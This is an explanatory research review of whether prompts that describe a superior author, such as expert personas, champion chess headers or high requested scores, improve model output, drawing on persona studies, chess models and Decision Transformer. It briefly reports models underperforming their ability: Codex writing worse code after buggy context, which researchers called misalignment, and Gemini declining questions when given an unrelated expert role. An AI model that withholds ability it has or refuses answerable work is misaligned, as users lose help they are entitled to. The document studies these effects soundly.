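Nardo argues that even a perfect text predictor will sometimes answer a bare question with a common mistake, such as that red angers a bull. Users found that they got better answers by first describing the person answering. In Nardo's example, Alice is sitting in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. She is Bob's smart and honest assistant, can consult an online encyclopaedia, and never repeats misconceptions. Bob then asks her for the capital of France. Nardo reports that this normally works better because, in real text, a reply is more likely to be right when the text describes the person replying as smart and honest.

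The same reasoning limits how much praise can help. Nardo had seen users write prompts like "Jane has 9000 IQ and she has access to a computationally unbounded hypercomputer". Such praise raises accuracy only if characters who receive it in the training text answer better than others. The average IQ is 100 and hardly anyone scores above 160, so a truthful narrator wouldn't describe Jane this way. A bad screenwriter might, and geniuses in bad films often make mistakes to serve the plot. Nardo therefore expects Jane to make more mistakes than Alice. The model would be more likely to write about Jane inventing gadgets, but less likely to produce a correct blueprint for one.

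This is Bayesian inference about who is telling the story:

P(narrator | description) ∝ P(narrator) × P(description | narrator)

Moderate praise can help while extreme praise hurts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose factual narrators write 90% of the passages where someone answers a question, and storytellers write the other 10%. The answerer is called "smart" in 2% of the factual passages and 4% of the stories, but is said to have an IQ of 9000 in only 1 factual passage in 10 million and 1 story in 100,000. In factual passages, answerers are right 80% of the time, or 90% if the narrator praises them. In stories, they are right 60% of the time whatever the narrator calls them.

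| Description of the answerer | Chance of a factual narrator | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 78% |
| Smart | 82% | 85% |
| IQ of 9000 | 8% | 62% |
| IQ of 9000, plus a line insisting that this is true | 4% | 61% |

The last row covers the case where storytellers and hoaxers insist on their truthfulness twice as often as factual narrators do. Nardo explains the problem using the philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark that there is no "outside-text". Readers trust a novel's blurb in a way they don't trust its characters. A prompt has no blurb, so the model can treat the line vouching for the story as possible fiction, like the rest of the text.

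Most of the post is about a related effect, which gives the post its title. Nardo argues that a rule often appears in texts where somebody breaks it, so a character who swears never to eat croissants may well turn out to love them. Alice, who "never says common misconceptions", could likewise turn out to say them.

Nardo's post makes an argument but reports no trial of Alice against Jane. A real model might take "9000 IQ" as an emphatic way of saying "smart", in which case Jane would do no worse than Alice. GPT-3.5 questioned newspapers dated after 2022, though inconsistently, which suggests that a model can treat an improbable detail as a sign that the text is made up.

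### Buggy code, followed by more

OpenAI had already found that the text before an answer could lower its quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a GPT model the company trained further on public code, wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap was wider in larger models, and it remained when the researchers added an instruction to write correct code. They called this misalignment rather than incompetence because the model could do better.

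One would expect all of this from a text predictor. Programmers who have made one mistake are likely to make another, so flawed code is likely to be followed by more flawed code. A larger model is better at recognising a careless author, just as a better predictor of the student's homework is more likely to reproduce her wrong answer. The instruction to write correct code has the same problem as Nardo's reassuring line, since careless programmers also write comments saying that their code should be correct.

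A follow-up, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), gave models the opening lines of programs with a likely mistake in them. Pass rates usually fell, but imitation may not be the only reason, because a program that starts badly is also harder to finish correctly. In one case, the opening tested whether two things were equal instead of different, and the model rearranged the rest of the program so that it still worked.

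In these experiments, context pulled the work down, whereas a superior-author prompt has to push it up.

### Expert roles on exam questions

By the mid-2020s, AI companies themselves recommended giving the model a role, sometimes a mildly flattering one. Researchers call such a role a persona. Google's guide advised users to assign one, and OpenAI's materials suggested "You are a world-class Python developer".

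Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as mother or friend. Their study, which they later extended to newer models, used 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 academic subjects and four families of models (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Some prompts assigned the persona to the model, as in "You are a lawyer", and others assigned it to the person the model was talking to. The control prompt contained only the question.

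No persona did significantly better than the control across the models. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered accuracy for particular models, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. Matching the role to the subject helped, but the estimated gain was about 0.4 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that answers varied more between personas than between the paraphrases. But Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the changes personas caused were about as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one.

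Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate the models would be if a user always picked the best of the 162 roles for each question. Accuracy rose significantly, but this is weak evidence of a large latent ability, because the calculation picks the role after seeing which answers were right. With 162 attempts per question, even guessing would score well. When the researchers trained programs to choose a role in advance, most did barely better than choosing at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

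*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, used harder questions and stronger praise. It drew 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in" followed by a field, and three other prompts described a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

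On the science questions, no expert prompt significantly improved any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised accuracy by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the model, but with so many prompts and models, it could also be chance. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from all five, including 8.9 points from the engineering expert (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8), but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not.

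Unsuitable roles hurt performance more than suitable ones helped. All three low-knowledge roles lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on the science questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of 25 trials on average, usually saying it lacked the expertise. The role didn't change what the model knew, but it kept the model from using knowledge it had used when given the question alone.

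The result is limited because the experiment's system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a user's message) already praised the model: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." Basil and colleagues therefore measured the effect of further praise.

### Where personas helped

Many earlier studies had reported gains from personas. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, one of which had a model play a coin to answer questions about coin flips. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models. Some did not test the model without a persona for comparison, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, so it is hard to tell how much the personas contributed.

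Luz de Araujo and colleagues then ran their own comparison, with nine models from three families and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Besides fixed roles such as "expert in math", they had another model read each question and name a suitable expert at each of three levels of detail, for example in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. The broad experts produced no significant gain overall, but the two narrower kinds did. With the middle level of detail, Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

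The gains were small, at about 0.8 points of accuracy for each step towards a narrower expert and about 0.7 for each step up in the role's education. A label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" also identifies which piece of mathematics the question is about, as well as praising the answerer. Expert roles never lowered accuracy on history questions, but they lowered it or made no difference in physics and engineering, where a user hoping for scientific research would most want them to help.

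Details irrelevant to the task also affected accuracy. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered it by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure comes from the most damaging of twelve names or six colours on a given task, so a typical name does much less harm. Still, details a novelist might add, such as a name or a seat in the Bodleian Library, can lower accuracy.

Larger benefits appear in open-ended work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, then wrote a version of each without the role. They ran both versions on eight models and had the largest Qwen3.5 model, itself one of the eight, grade the answers against checklists. The role raised the grade for expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points for the four Qwen3.5 models, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash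 and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. Llama 3.3 gained only about one point and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nothing. The average gain remained when they excluded the model that had graded itself.

In one case, a user wanted Python code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", it chose a method suited to rare outcomes and warned that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can worsen a brain injury. The depth grade rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The role evidently brought out knowledge the model already had.

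The role also had drawbacks. Every model followed explicit instructions, such as a required number of sentences, less accurately, with drops of 17 to 30 points. Answers in character tended to contain more concrete details that nothing in the conversation supported. Of 321 such failures by the largest Qwen model, a third were statistics and a quarter were named people or institutions. Ji and colleagues attribute this increase mostly to longer answers, since the difference disappeared once they allowed for length. The gain in depth remained, and human graders broadly agreed with it.

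Ji and colleagues couldn't settle whether giving models a role made their answers more correct. The main grader gave most models higher marks for accuracy when they had a role, but the direction of the effect changed when graders from other companies judged the answers. Critics of superior-author prompts would predict this combination of greater expert depth and uncertain correctness. Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work also describes PRISM, a 2026 study in which expert personas helped with tasks that depend on style and conduct but hurt factual recall.

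### A character that is already competent

All the models in these persona experiments were post-trained. Nardo's argument is about a text predictor that has to infer who is answering, and post-training largely settles that. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* summarises post-training as teaching the model that one persona, the Assistant, writes all of its text.

Developers once got this character through prompting alone. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a base model's input, so that a helpful reply became the likely continuation. Post-training makes the change permanent. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its Assistant character. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful and professional human characters. The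 same direction exists in the corresponding base models, which suggests that post-training selects a competent character from those the model has learned to predict.

If so, praise in the prompt can add little. Suppose a base model gives a 50% probability that the answerer is competent, and a post-trained model gives 98%. A description that is five times as common for competent people as for incompetent ones raises the base model's figure to 83%, but the post-trained model's only to 99.6%. A description that is five times as common for incompetent people lowers the post-trained model's figure to 91%, a loss of 7 points compared with a gain of less than 2 from the praise. This fits the Wharton finding that layperson and toddler personas do harm while world-class expert personas do little good.

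A simpler explanation for the harm is that developers train chatbots to do as users ask, so telling one that it is a toddler amounts to asking for a toddler's answers. The gains in open-ended work are also compatible with the model already playing a competent character. Calling it a data scientist specifies what kind of answer the user wants, which may not be clear by default.

Giving the same personas and questions to the base and post-trained versions of one model would test the explanation directly. The closest result for a model without post-training is the effect of Gao and colleagues' web addresses, but they had trained that model to use addresses, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary base model.

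### Credentials nobody could have

None of the persona experiments described here tested an impossible credential. "World-class expert" is the highest praise in any of them, and many real people fit it. Zheng and colleagues removed rarely used roles from their list. They found slightly higher accuracy with roles whose names are common in books and with prompts that were more probable under the model. Nardo would expect this pattern, but the effects were weak, and for Llama and Qwen, accuracy was higher with less probable prompts.

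A direct test would ask a base model the same questions while describing the answerer as having an IQ of 100, 130, 160, 200 or 9000. If Nardo is right, accuracy should rise with the stated IQ until the figure becomes unbelievable, then fall as more of the continuations read like stories. In a post-trained model, accuracy should barely change. The test needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, since the others would not show an effect. A similar experiment could use chess, with champions' names in place of IQ scores.

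## Chess models: naming a champion, and learning only from weak players

The rules of chess decide who has won, so researchers can measure how well a model plays and compare it with people, whereas graders in persona experiments can disagree about whether a role made an answer more correct. Text predictors can play because people have published huge numbers of games as text, usually with the players' names and ratings at the top. Researchers can test whether naming a champion in the prompt improves a model's moves, and whether a model trained only on weak players' games becomes stronger than any of those players.

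### Game notation and ratings

Most published games use portable game notation (PGN). A PGN file opens with a header that gives the event, date, players' names and ratings, and result, followed by the moves. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White then moved a knight to f3. To play against a text predictor, a user types a header and the moves so far, and the model writes the next move.

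A header that names two champions is a kind of superior-author prompt, but it has an advantage over a textbook dated 2050 because real collections contain many headers with different ratings, each followed by moves of roughly that standard. A model can learn from these examples what a high rating implies.

Chess ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which the expected score depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives a rating of 2831 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and an estimated 3642 for Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Stockfish also has weaker settings, starting at about 1320 for level 0, so it is a convenient opponent of known strength. Ratings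 from different organisations are not directly comparable, and those on the website Lichess tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

### What headers did for GPT-3.5

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting, and users soon found that it played chess well. Their findings about headers are now mostly of historical interest. According to Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, models that reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, could beat an average chess.com player by September 2025.

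In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) prompted a language model with a header for a drawn game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. The model beat Carlini, though he describes himself as a very casual player. He wrote that the names and ratings didn't matter much, but he ran no comparison to test this.

One of Carlini's games shows that naming a champion in the prompt does not guarantee good moves. Carlini began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model, playing as "Carlsen", brought out its own king, one of the worst possible replies. Carlini's explanation was that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and their opponents often copy them, as happened in a real game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The model therefore made a good prediction of what a champion would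 do in such a game, even though the move was terrible.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand chess puzzles taken from real games. He first gave it the moves of the original game up to the puzzle, then a different sequence that reached the same position through legal but absurd moves, with players giving away their queens. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd sequences. Carlini suggested that the odd moves may have led the model to predict the moves of weaker players. They may also just have made it harder for the model to track where the pieces were.

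In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher compared two prompt headers over several hundred games against Stockfish. One was for a world championship match between Carlsen (2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812). The other was for an ordinary tournament in Rennes between "MVL, Magnus" (2737) and "Ivanchuk, Ian" (2612), which are muddled versions of grandmasters' names. At a temperature of zero, with illegal moves counted as losses, the model's estimated rating was 1742 with the championship header and 1752 with the other. Acher concluded that there is no magic prompt.

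The comparison is narrower than that conclusion, because both headers describe elite players. It suggests that naming the world's best player has no benefit beyond giving a grandmaster's rating, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a rating of 1000. Only 99 of the games used the altered header, so the comparison could also have missed a modest effect.

The forum post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* came closer to varying the rating itself, in a test on the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. The system prompt described the model as a chess tutor and asked for moves that "correspond to play at a 2000 elo level". Removing the request for 2000-elo play made very little difference. Other changes that should have been trivial, such as adding examples of the output format, had large effects. Among the prompts that almost always produced recognisable chess moves, the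 share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%.

The same model did markedly better when it continued games by players rated 1800 or more than games by players rated below 1400. This fits the idea that a model's level of play depends more on the skill shown in the earlier moves than on a claim about skill, though weak players' games may also reach positions that are harder to play.

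The training data may explain why headers had so little effect. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI selected GPT-3.5's games in the same way, the data contained little weak play for a grandmaster's header to rule out. Carlini similarly guessed that most games people post online are good.

The form of the prompt mattered more than the names in it. Acher estimated the rating of GPT-4, a newer model that OpenAI had trained for chat, at 1305, compared with 1696 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct over all its games. GPT-4 made an illegal move in 32% of its games against Stockfish. Acher thought the chat training was the main reason for GPT-4's weaker play, though he couldn't rule out differences in the data. A PGN file may thus have brought out an ability that stayed hidden in conversation, because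 it resembles the documents in which people record chess games, whoever is playing.

### A measure of skill inside a chess model

Carlini couldn't tell whether absurd moves made the model predict weak players or just lose track of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found evidence that much smaller models do infer players' skill. He trained models with 25 and 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million Lichess games, without showing them the players' ratings.

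Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. Learning to predict the next character had therefore produced an estimate of the players' skill, because strong and weak players make different moves.

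A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test for this use, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this "skill vector" to the model's activity, or subtracted it, during games against Stockfish level 0. Each figure below is the larger model's win rate over 5,000 games.

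| Start of the game | Unchanged model | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random opening moves made the model play much worse, and adding the skill vector recovered a good part of the loss. Karvonen thinks the model predicts beginners' moves because a game that starts with random moves looks like a game between beginners. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this. The unchanged model could evidently have played better in these positions than it did. This makes Carlini's first explanation of his puzzle results more likely, although he tested GPT-3.5, a different and far larger model.

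In normal games, adding the vector gained less than 3 points. Karvonen points out that the average game in the training data had a rating of 1690, above the model's own level. The model was already trained to predict players better than itself, so there was little ability left to bring out. Adding more of the vector didn't help either, because too much made the model write illegal moves and random characters.

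### Ratings as an input, and training on one champion

Some chess models take the rating as a separate input. Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses for its experiments, receives the position on the board and each player's rating band, one of eleven from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It is trained to match what people in each band play, including their mistakes, so its play in the same position changes with the band. The top band groups everyone rated 2000 or more, so a user can't ask for the play of someone better than the people in the data.

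The rating also changes how such a network arrives at a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) raised the rating input in 18 small steps while keeping the network fixed. It studied positions where the network preferred a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) at every rating. At each step, the computation behind that move shifted towards deeper layers. The finding covers one network and one type of move, but it suggests that a skill setting does more than choose among finished answers.

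*CHSM8* (2026) went further than naming a champion. It took a chess model rated about 1890 and trained copies of it, each on only 1,000 to 10,000 games by a single named player. Each new model then played 1,000 games against Stockfish. Nearly all of them stayed within the original model's margin of error, 1870 to 1909. The Wesley So model was rated 1910, and the Hikaru Nakamura model fell below the range. Both men are among the strongest players in the world, with ratings hundreds of points higher. The goal was imitation rather than strength, so the results don't mean the project failed, but they do suggest that a model can pick up a champion's preferences from thousands of his games without picking up the calculation behind them.

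### Why plain sampling can't beat the best player

The header, vector and rating band each select a level of play that the model has already learned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out to define and produce a different case, in which the model plays better than everyone in its data.

In their setting, *k* experts supply the training data. For each input, such as a chess position, one expert picked at random provides the output, such as a move. A reward measures how good each output is, and an expert's quality is their average reward over a set of test inputs. A model shows "transcendence" if its average reward on the same inputs is higher than that of the best single expert.

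Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that a perfect predictor never achieves this at a temperature of 1, where it samples from the probabilities it has learned. Those probabilities are the average of the experts' own probabilities, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(model) = (1/*k*) × [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert *k*)] ≤ R(best expert)

An average can't be higher than the largest number that goes into it. The result holds even with unlimited data, so a better predictor would not get around it.

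This also limits what headers can do. A header that identifies strong players makes the model give them more weight in the average. At most, the model gives all the weight to the best player and plays exactly as well as that player. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely for every input, and Zhang and colleagues note that the limit may disappear without this assumption. For instance, if one player appears mostly in openings and another mostly in endgames, and each is best in their own phase, a predictor that imitates the usual player in each phase could beat both.

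### Low temperature as a vote

At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the most probable output. Because its probabilities are an average over the experts, this is the output with the most support among them. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although an output can win with far less than half the votes.

They prove (Proposition 2) that sampling at every temperature below some threshold earns more than the best expert if and only if always picking the most probable output does. They also prove that both earn more than the best expert in two simple cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is perfect on one part of the inputs and guesses on the rest.

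In an invented example of the vote, three players each find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time. Otherwise, each makes a favourite mistake, different from the other players' mistakes. The model learns the average of the three players, which gives the best move 40% and each mistake 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as each player does. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because 40% is more than 20%.

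Now suppose all three players have the same favourite mistake, but each is as good as before. The average gives that mistake 60% and the best move 40%, so the vote is always wrong. If two of them share a mistake and the third has a different one, the shared mistake gets 40% and ties with the best move.

The table also gives the chance of the best move at intermediate temperatures. The usual rule raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

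| Temperature | Three different mistakes | Two players share a mistake | All share one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 48% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore helps when people's errors are scattered and harms when they share the same error. Students who believe that (a + b)² equals a² + b² all make the same mistake, so a vote among them would always give the wrong answer.

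### Training on players rated up to 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a series of text predictors with 50 million parameters each. They started with about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023, and for each model they removed every game with a player rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained the models on only the moves and result of each game, one character at a time, without the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board.

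Each finished model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had used other programs to measure the levels' Lichess ratings, which were about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5.

At the lowest temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first at about 1450. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000, so the model trained on the weaker players would easily beat all of them. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as one would expect from Proposition 1. In Acher's earlier games, GPT-3.5 had similarly dropped from 1742 to 1519 when he raised its temperature from 0 to 0.8.

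To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the model trained on players up to 1000. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, and one of its top five moves 66.9% of the time, up from 56.3%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

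Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. The vote removes many of these blunders, which is enough to win more games. The model still missed the best move in about 70% of positions. Its strength came more from avoiding bad moves that each of the players it learned from would sometimes have made than from finding moves they couldn't see.

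The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data had too little variety. They looked at the moves people played in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that the moves varied less as the rating limit rose. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. They attribute the stronger players' mistakes to gaps in knowledge, many of which those players share.

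This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three data sets and mostly from openings and endgames, since positions from the middle of a game rarely repeat. Network size is another possible explanation. All three models had 50 million parameters and none clearly passed a rating of 1500, which may be about as well as a network of that size can learn to play from move lists. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish the two explanations.

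Zhang and colleagues also report that low temperature helped outside chess. Language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures. In a simulation with five noisy experts and ten possible answers, a simple model beat the best expert when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low. They mention telling a model what score to reach as another possible way to surpass the data.

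### Fewer errors, but no new solutions

Zhang and colleagues warn that their result shows only the "denoising of errors" and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. This follows because a move can win the vote only if many players would make it, so ChessFormer's strength came from moves that weak players already chose fairly often.

Voting works unusually well in chess because a position has only a few dozen legal moves, and even a beginner often finds the best one. In the invented collection of 1,000 proofs of an open problem, however, correct proofs were far too rare to win a vote, so the setting that made ChessFormer stronger than its players would remove the idea a researcher wants.

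A vote could still help with routine parts of research, such as long calculations, literature summaries and statistical code, where competent people know what to do but sometimes make mistakes. Removing these one-off errors would be very useful. A vote would not help with an error that a whole field shares, and papers are often important because they overturn such errors.

### Selecting experts and combining what they know

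Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish the vote from two other ways a model can do better than each of its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places, so a model couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else.

In the test of voting, each expert had true beliefs about a fraction of the facts and false beliefs about the rest, independently of the other experts. A model trained on 100 experts who were each right on 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 spread their false answers over many possibilities, so the truth usually gets the most votes.

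Skill selection covers the more realistic case where people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions. A vote fails in this case, but a model can still learn the right answers if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Abreu and colleagues varied how closely their experts kept to their own subjects. When enough experts mostly kept to them, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even if each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This result is more hopeful for prompts that name a suitable source, because it depends on the model using the question's text to identify the people who know the answer.

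Skill generalization comes closest to Sutskever's imaginary person who combines the strengths of several real ones. Here the model must answer questions that need two facts no single expert knows together. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the experts' single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's subject. It answered 34% of two-step questions that crossed subjects correctly, compared with 20% for a method that relied on shortcuts. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

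The model's accuracy rose sharply, to above 60%, when it could write out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, before answering. Once the name is written, each remaining question is one that some expert could answer, so the task becomes skill selection. The gain also fits Yudkowsky's point that a model has only one pass through its layers for each token, since writing a step down gives it more passes.

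These results support the claim that a predictor can combine knowledge that its sources held separately, at least for chains of two simple facts. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", and none of their questions required a fact that every expert lacked.

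## Decision Transformer: asking for a higher score than any in the data

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, lets a user ask for a level of play by entering a number, much like the rating input of some chess models. Researchers train a sequence model on recorded attempts at a task and their scores, and the user then requests a higher score than any of the attempts reached. This is the simplest form of the superior-author prompt. The request contains no dates or endorsements that could suggest fiction, and the model's score on the task shows whether it met the request.

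### Training on attempts and their scores

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-type network on recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. The network learned to predict the next action in the record. Reinforcement learning methods often instead train a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, then choose the action with the highest estimate. The total reward collected over an attempt is its return.

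Each step of the record consists of the return still to come, the state (what the player can see) and the action. If an attempt earns 0 points, then 1, then 1, the returns still to come at its three steps are 2, 2 and 1. To use the trained model, a user enters the starting state and a target return. The model picks an action, the game gives a reward, and a program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step.

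The method can learn from poor attempts as well as good ones. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), which describes a forerunner, explains that actions leading to mediocre returns are correct examples of how to get mediocre returns.

For a perfect predictor, the request works as follows:

P(action | state, return) ∝ P(action | state) × P(return | state, action)

The first factor on the right is how often the recorded players took the action in that state, and the second is how often the requested return followed when they did. This is the same calculation as for endorsements in the invented collection of 1,000 proofs. Asking for a high return favours the actions that most often came before high returns in the data.

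### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues varied the target return widely and found that requested and achieved returns were "highly correlated" on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two tasks in which simulated robots learn to run and walk.

One test shows how well asking for a high score can pick out rare successes. A player has to collect a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, but after training only on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. A few hundred of those attempts had succeeded, though, and a model trained to imitate only the successful ones did just as well (95.1%).

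The result that comes closest to what a superior-author prompt is meant to achieve is from Seaquest, an Atari game. Chen and colleagues report that they could request returns above the highest in the data, and conclude that the model "is sometimes capable of extrapolation". With a target of 1,450 points, it scored 1,129 on average over three training runs. The same network trained without return labels scored 969, so most of the score did not depend on the request, and the spreads of the two results overlap. Even the network without labels outscored the maximum implied by the paper's list of training settings. The two sets of figures may therefore use different scales, so it is hard to say how far the model went beyond its data. A professional player scores about 42,000, so any extrapolation was at a very low level of play.

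Asking for a higher score did not always help. On Qbert, where the target was also well above the data's maximum, the model scored 2,216 and the network without labels scored 2,464, though results varied widely between runs. For the running robot, Chen and colleagues got better results by requesting half of an expert's return than all of it, and they attributed this to the lower returns in that data.

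They also checked whether the model did more than imitate the best attempts. With plentiful data from the robot tasks, it mostly didn't. On a scale where an expert scores 100, it averaged 56.1, and a network trained on only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. The labels were more useful with the much smaller Atari data. On Breakout, the model scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, while imitating the best 10% gave 28.5. The model had also learned how the game works from the worse attempts, which is an advantage over discarding them.

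### Joining the halves of two attempts

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny problem to show a limit of the method. Whatever the player does, they start in state 1, move to state 2 and finish in state 3. In each of the first two states, the player chooses between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. The data contains two attempts.

| Attempt | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Return |
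|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded attempt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second recorded attempt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best possible, not in the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Between them, the two attempts contain every action in both states, and nothing happens by chance. A person who read the records would copy the second attempt's first move and the first attempt's second move. The model fails to do this reliably, for the following reasons:

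1. In state 1, both records have a return of 1 still to come. One shows the paying action and the other the worthless one, so the model learns to give each 50%.
2. The user asks for 2, a label that appears nowhere in the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that a model given an unfamiliar label falls back on what it learned from familiar labels in the same state. It therefore still takes the worthless action half the time, and can then earn 1 point at most.
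3. If it happens to take the paying action, the target falls to 1. In state 2, that label always came with the paying action, so a model that considers only the current state and target makes the right move and earns 2.

So the average return is at most 1.5, even though 2 is possible. Conventional reinforcement learning methods avoid this shortfall by working backwards. State 2 is worth 1 point to a player who acts well there, so the action that earns a point in state 1 is worth 2 in total.

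The label "one point still to come" is also the same whether the current action or a later one earns the point. Zhou and colleagues construct two problems that reward different actions but produce identical records of state, label and action. A method that learns only from the current step's record must fail on at least one of them.

They also tested larger cases. In a maze, half of the recorded attempts reached the goal by a detour and the other half went only part of the way along the shorter route. The best recorded attempt scored 71.8, and Decision Transformer scored 57.2. In three robot tasks, some recordings showed only the first stage, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second, such as taking out an object. Decision Transformer never completed any of these tasks.

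Zhou and colleagues' own method trains one model of how the environment responds and another of how the recorded players behave. It uses both to simulate new attempts and keeps those with a higher predicted return than anything in the data. A return-conditioned model trained on these simulated attempts scored 91.5 in the maze and completed the robot tasks 48% to 68% of the time. The model therefore needs better attempts to train on, even if they are only simulated, before a request for a higher score can select them.

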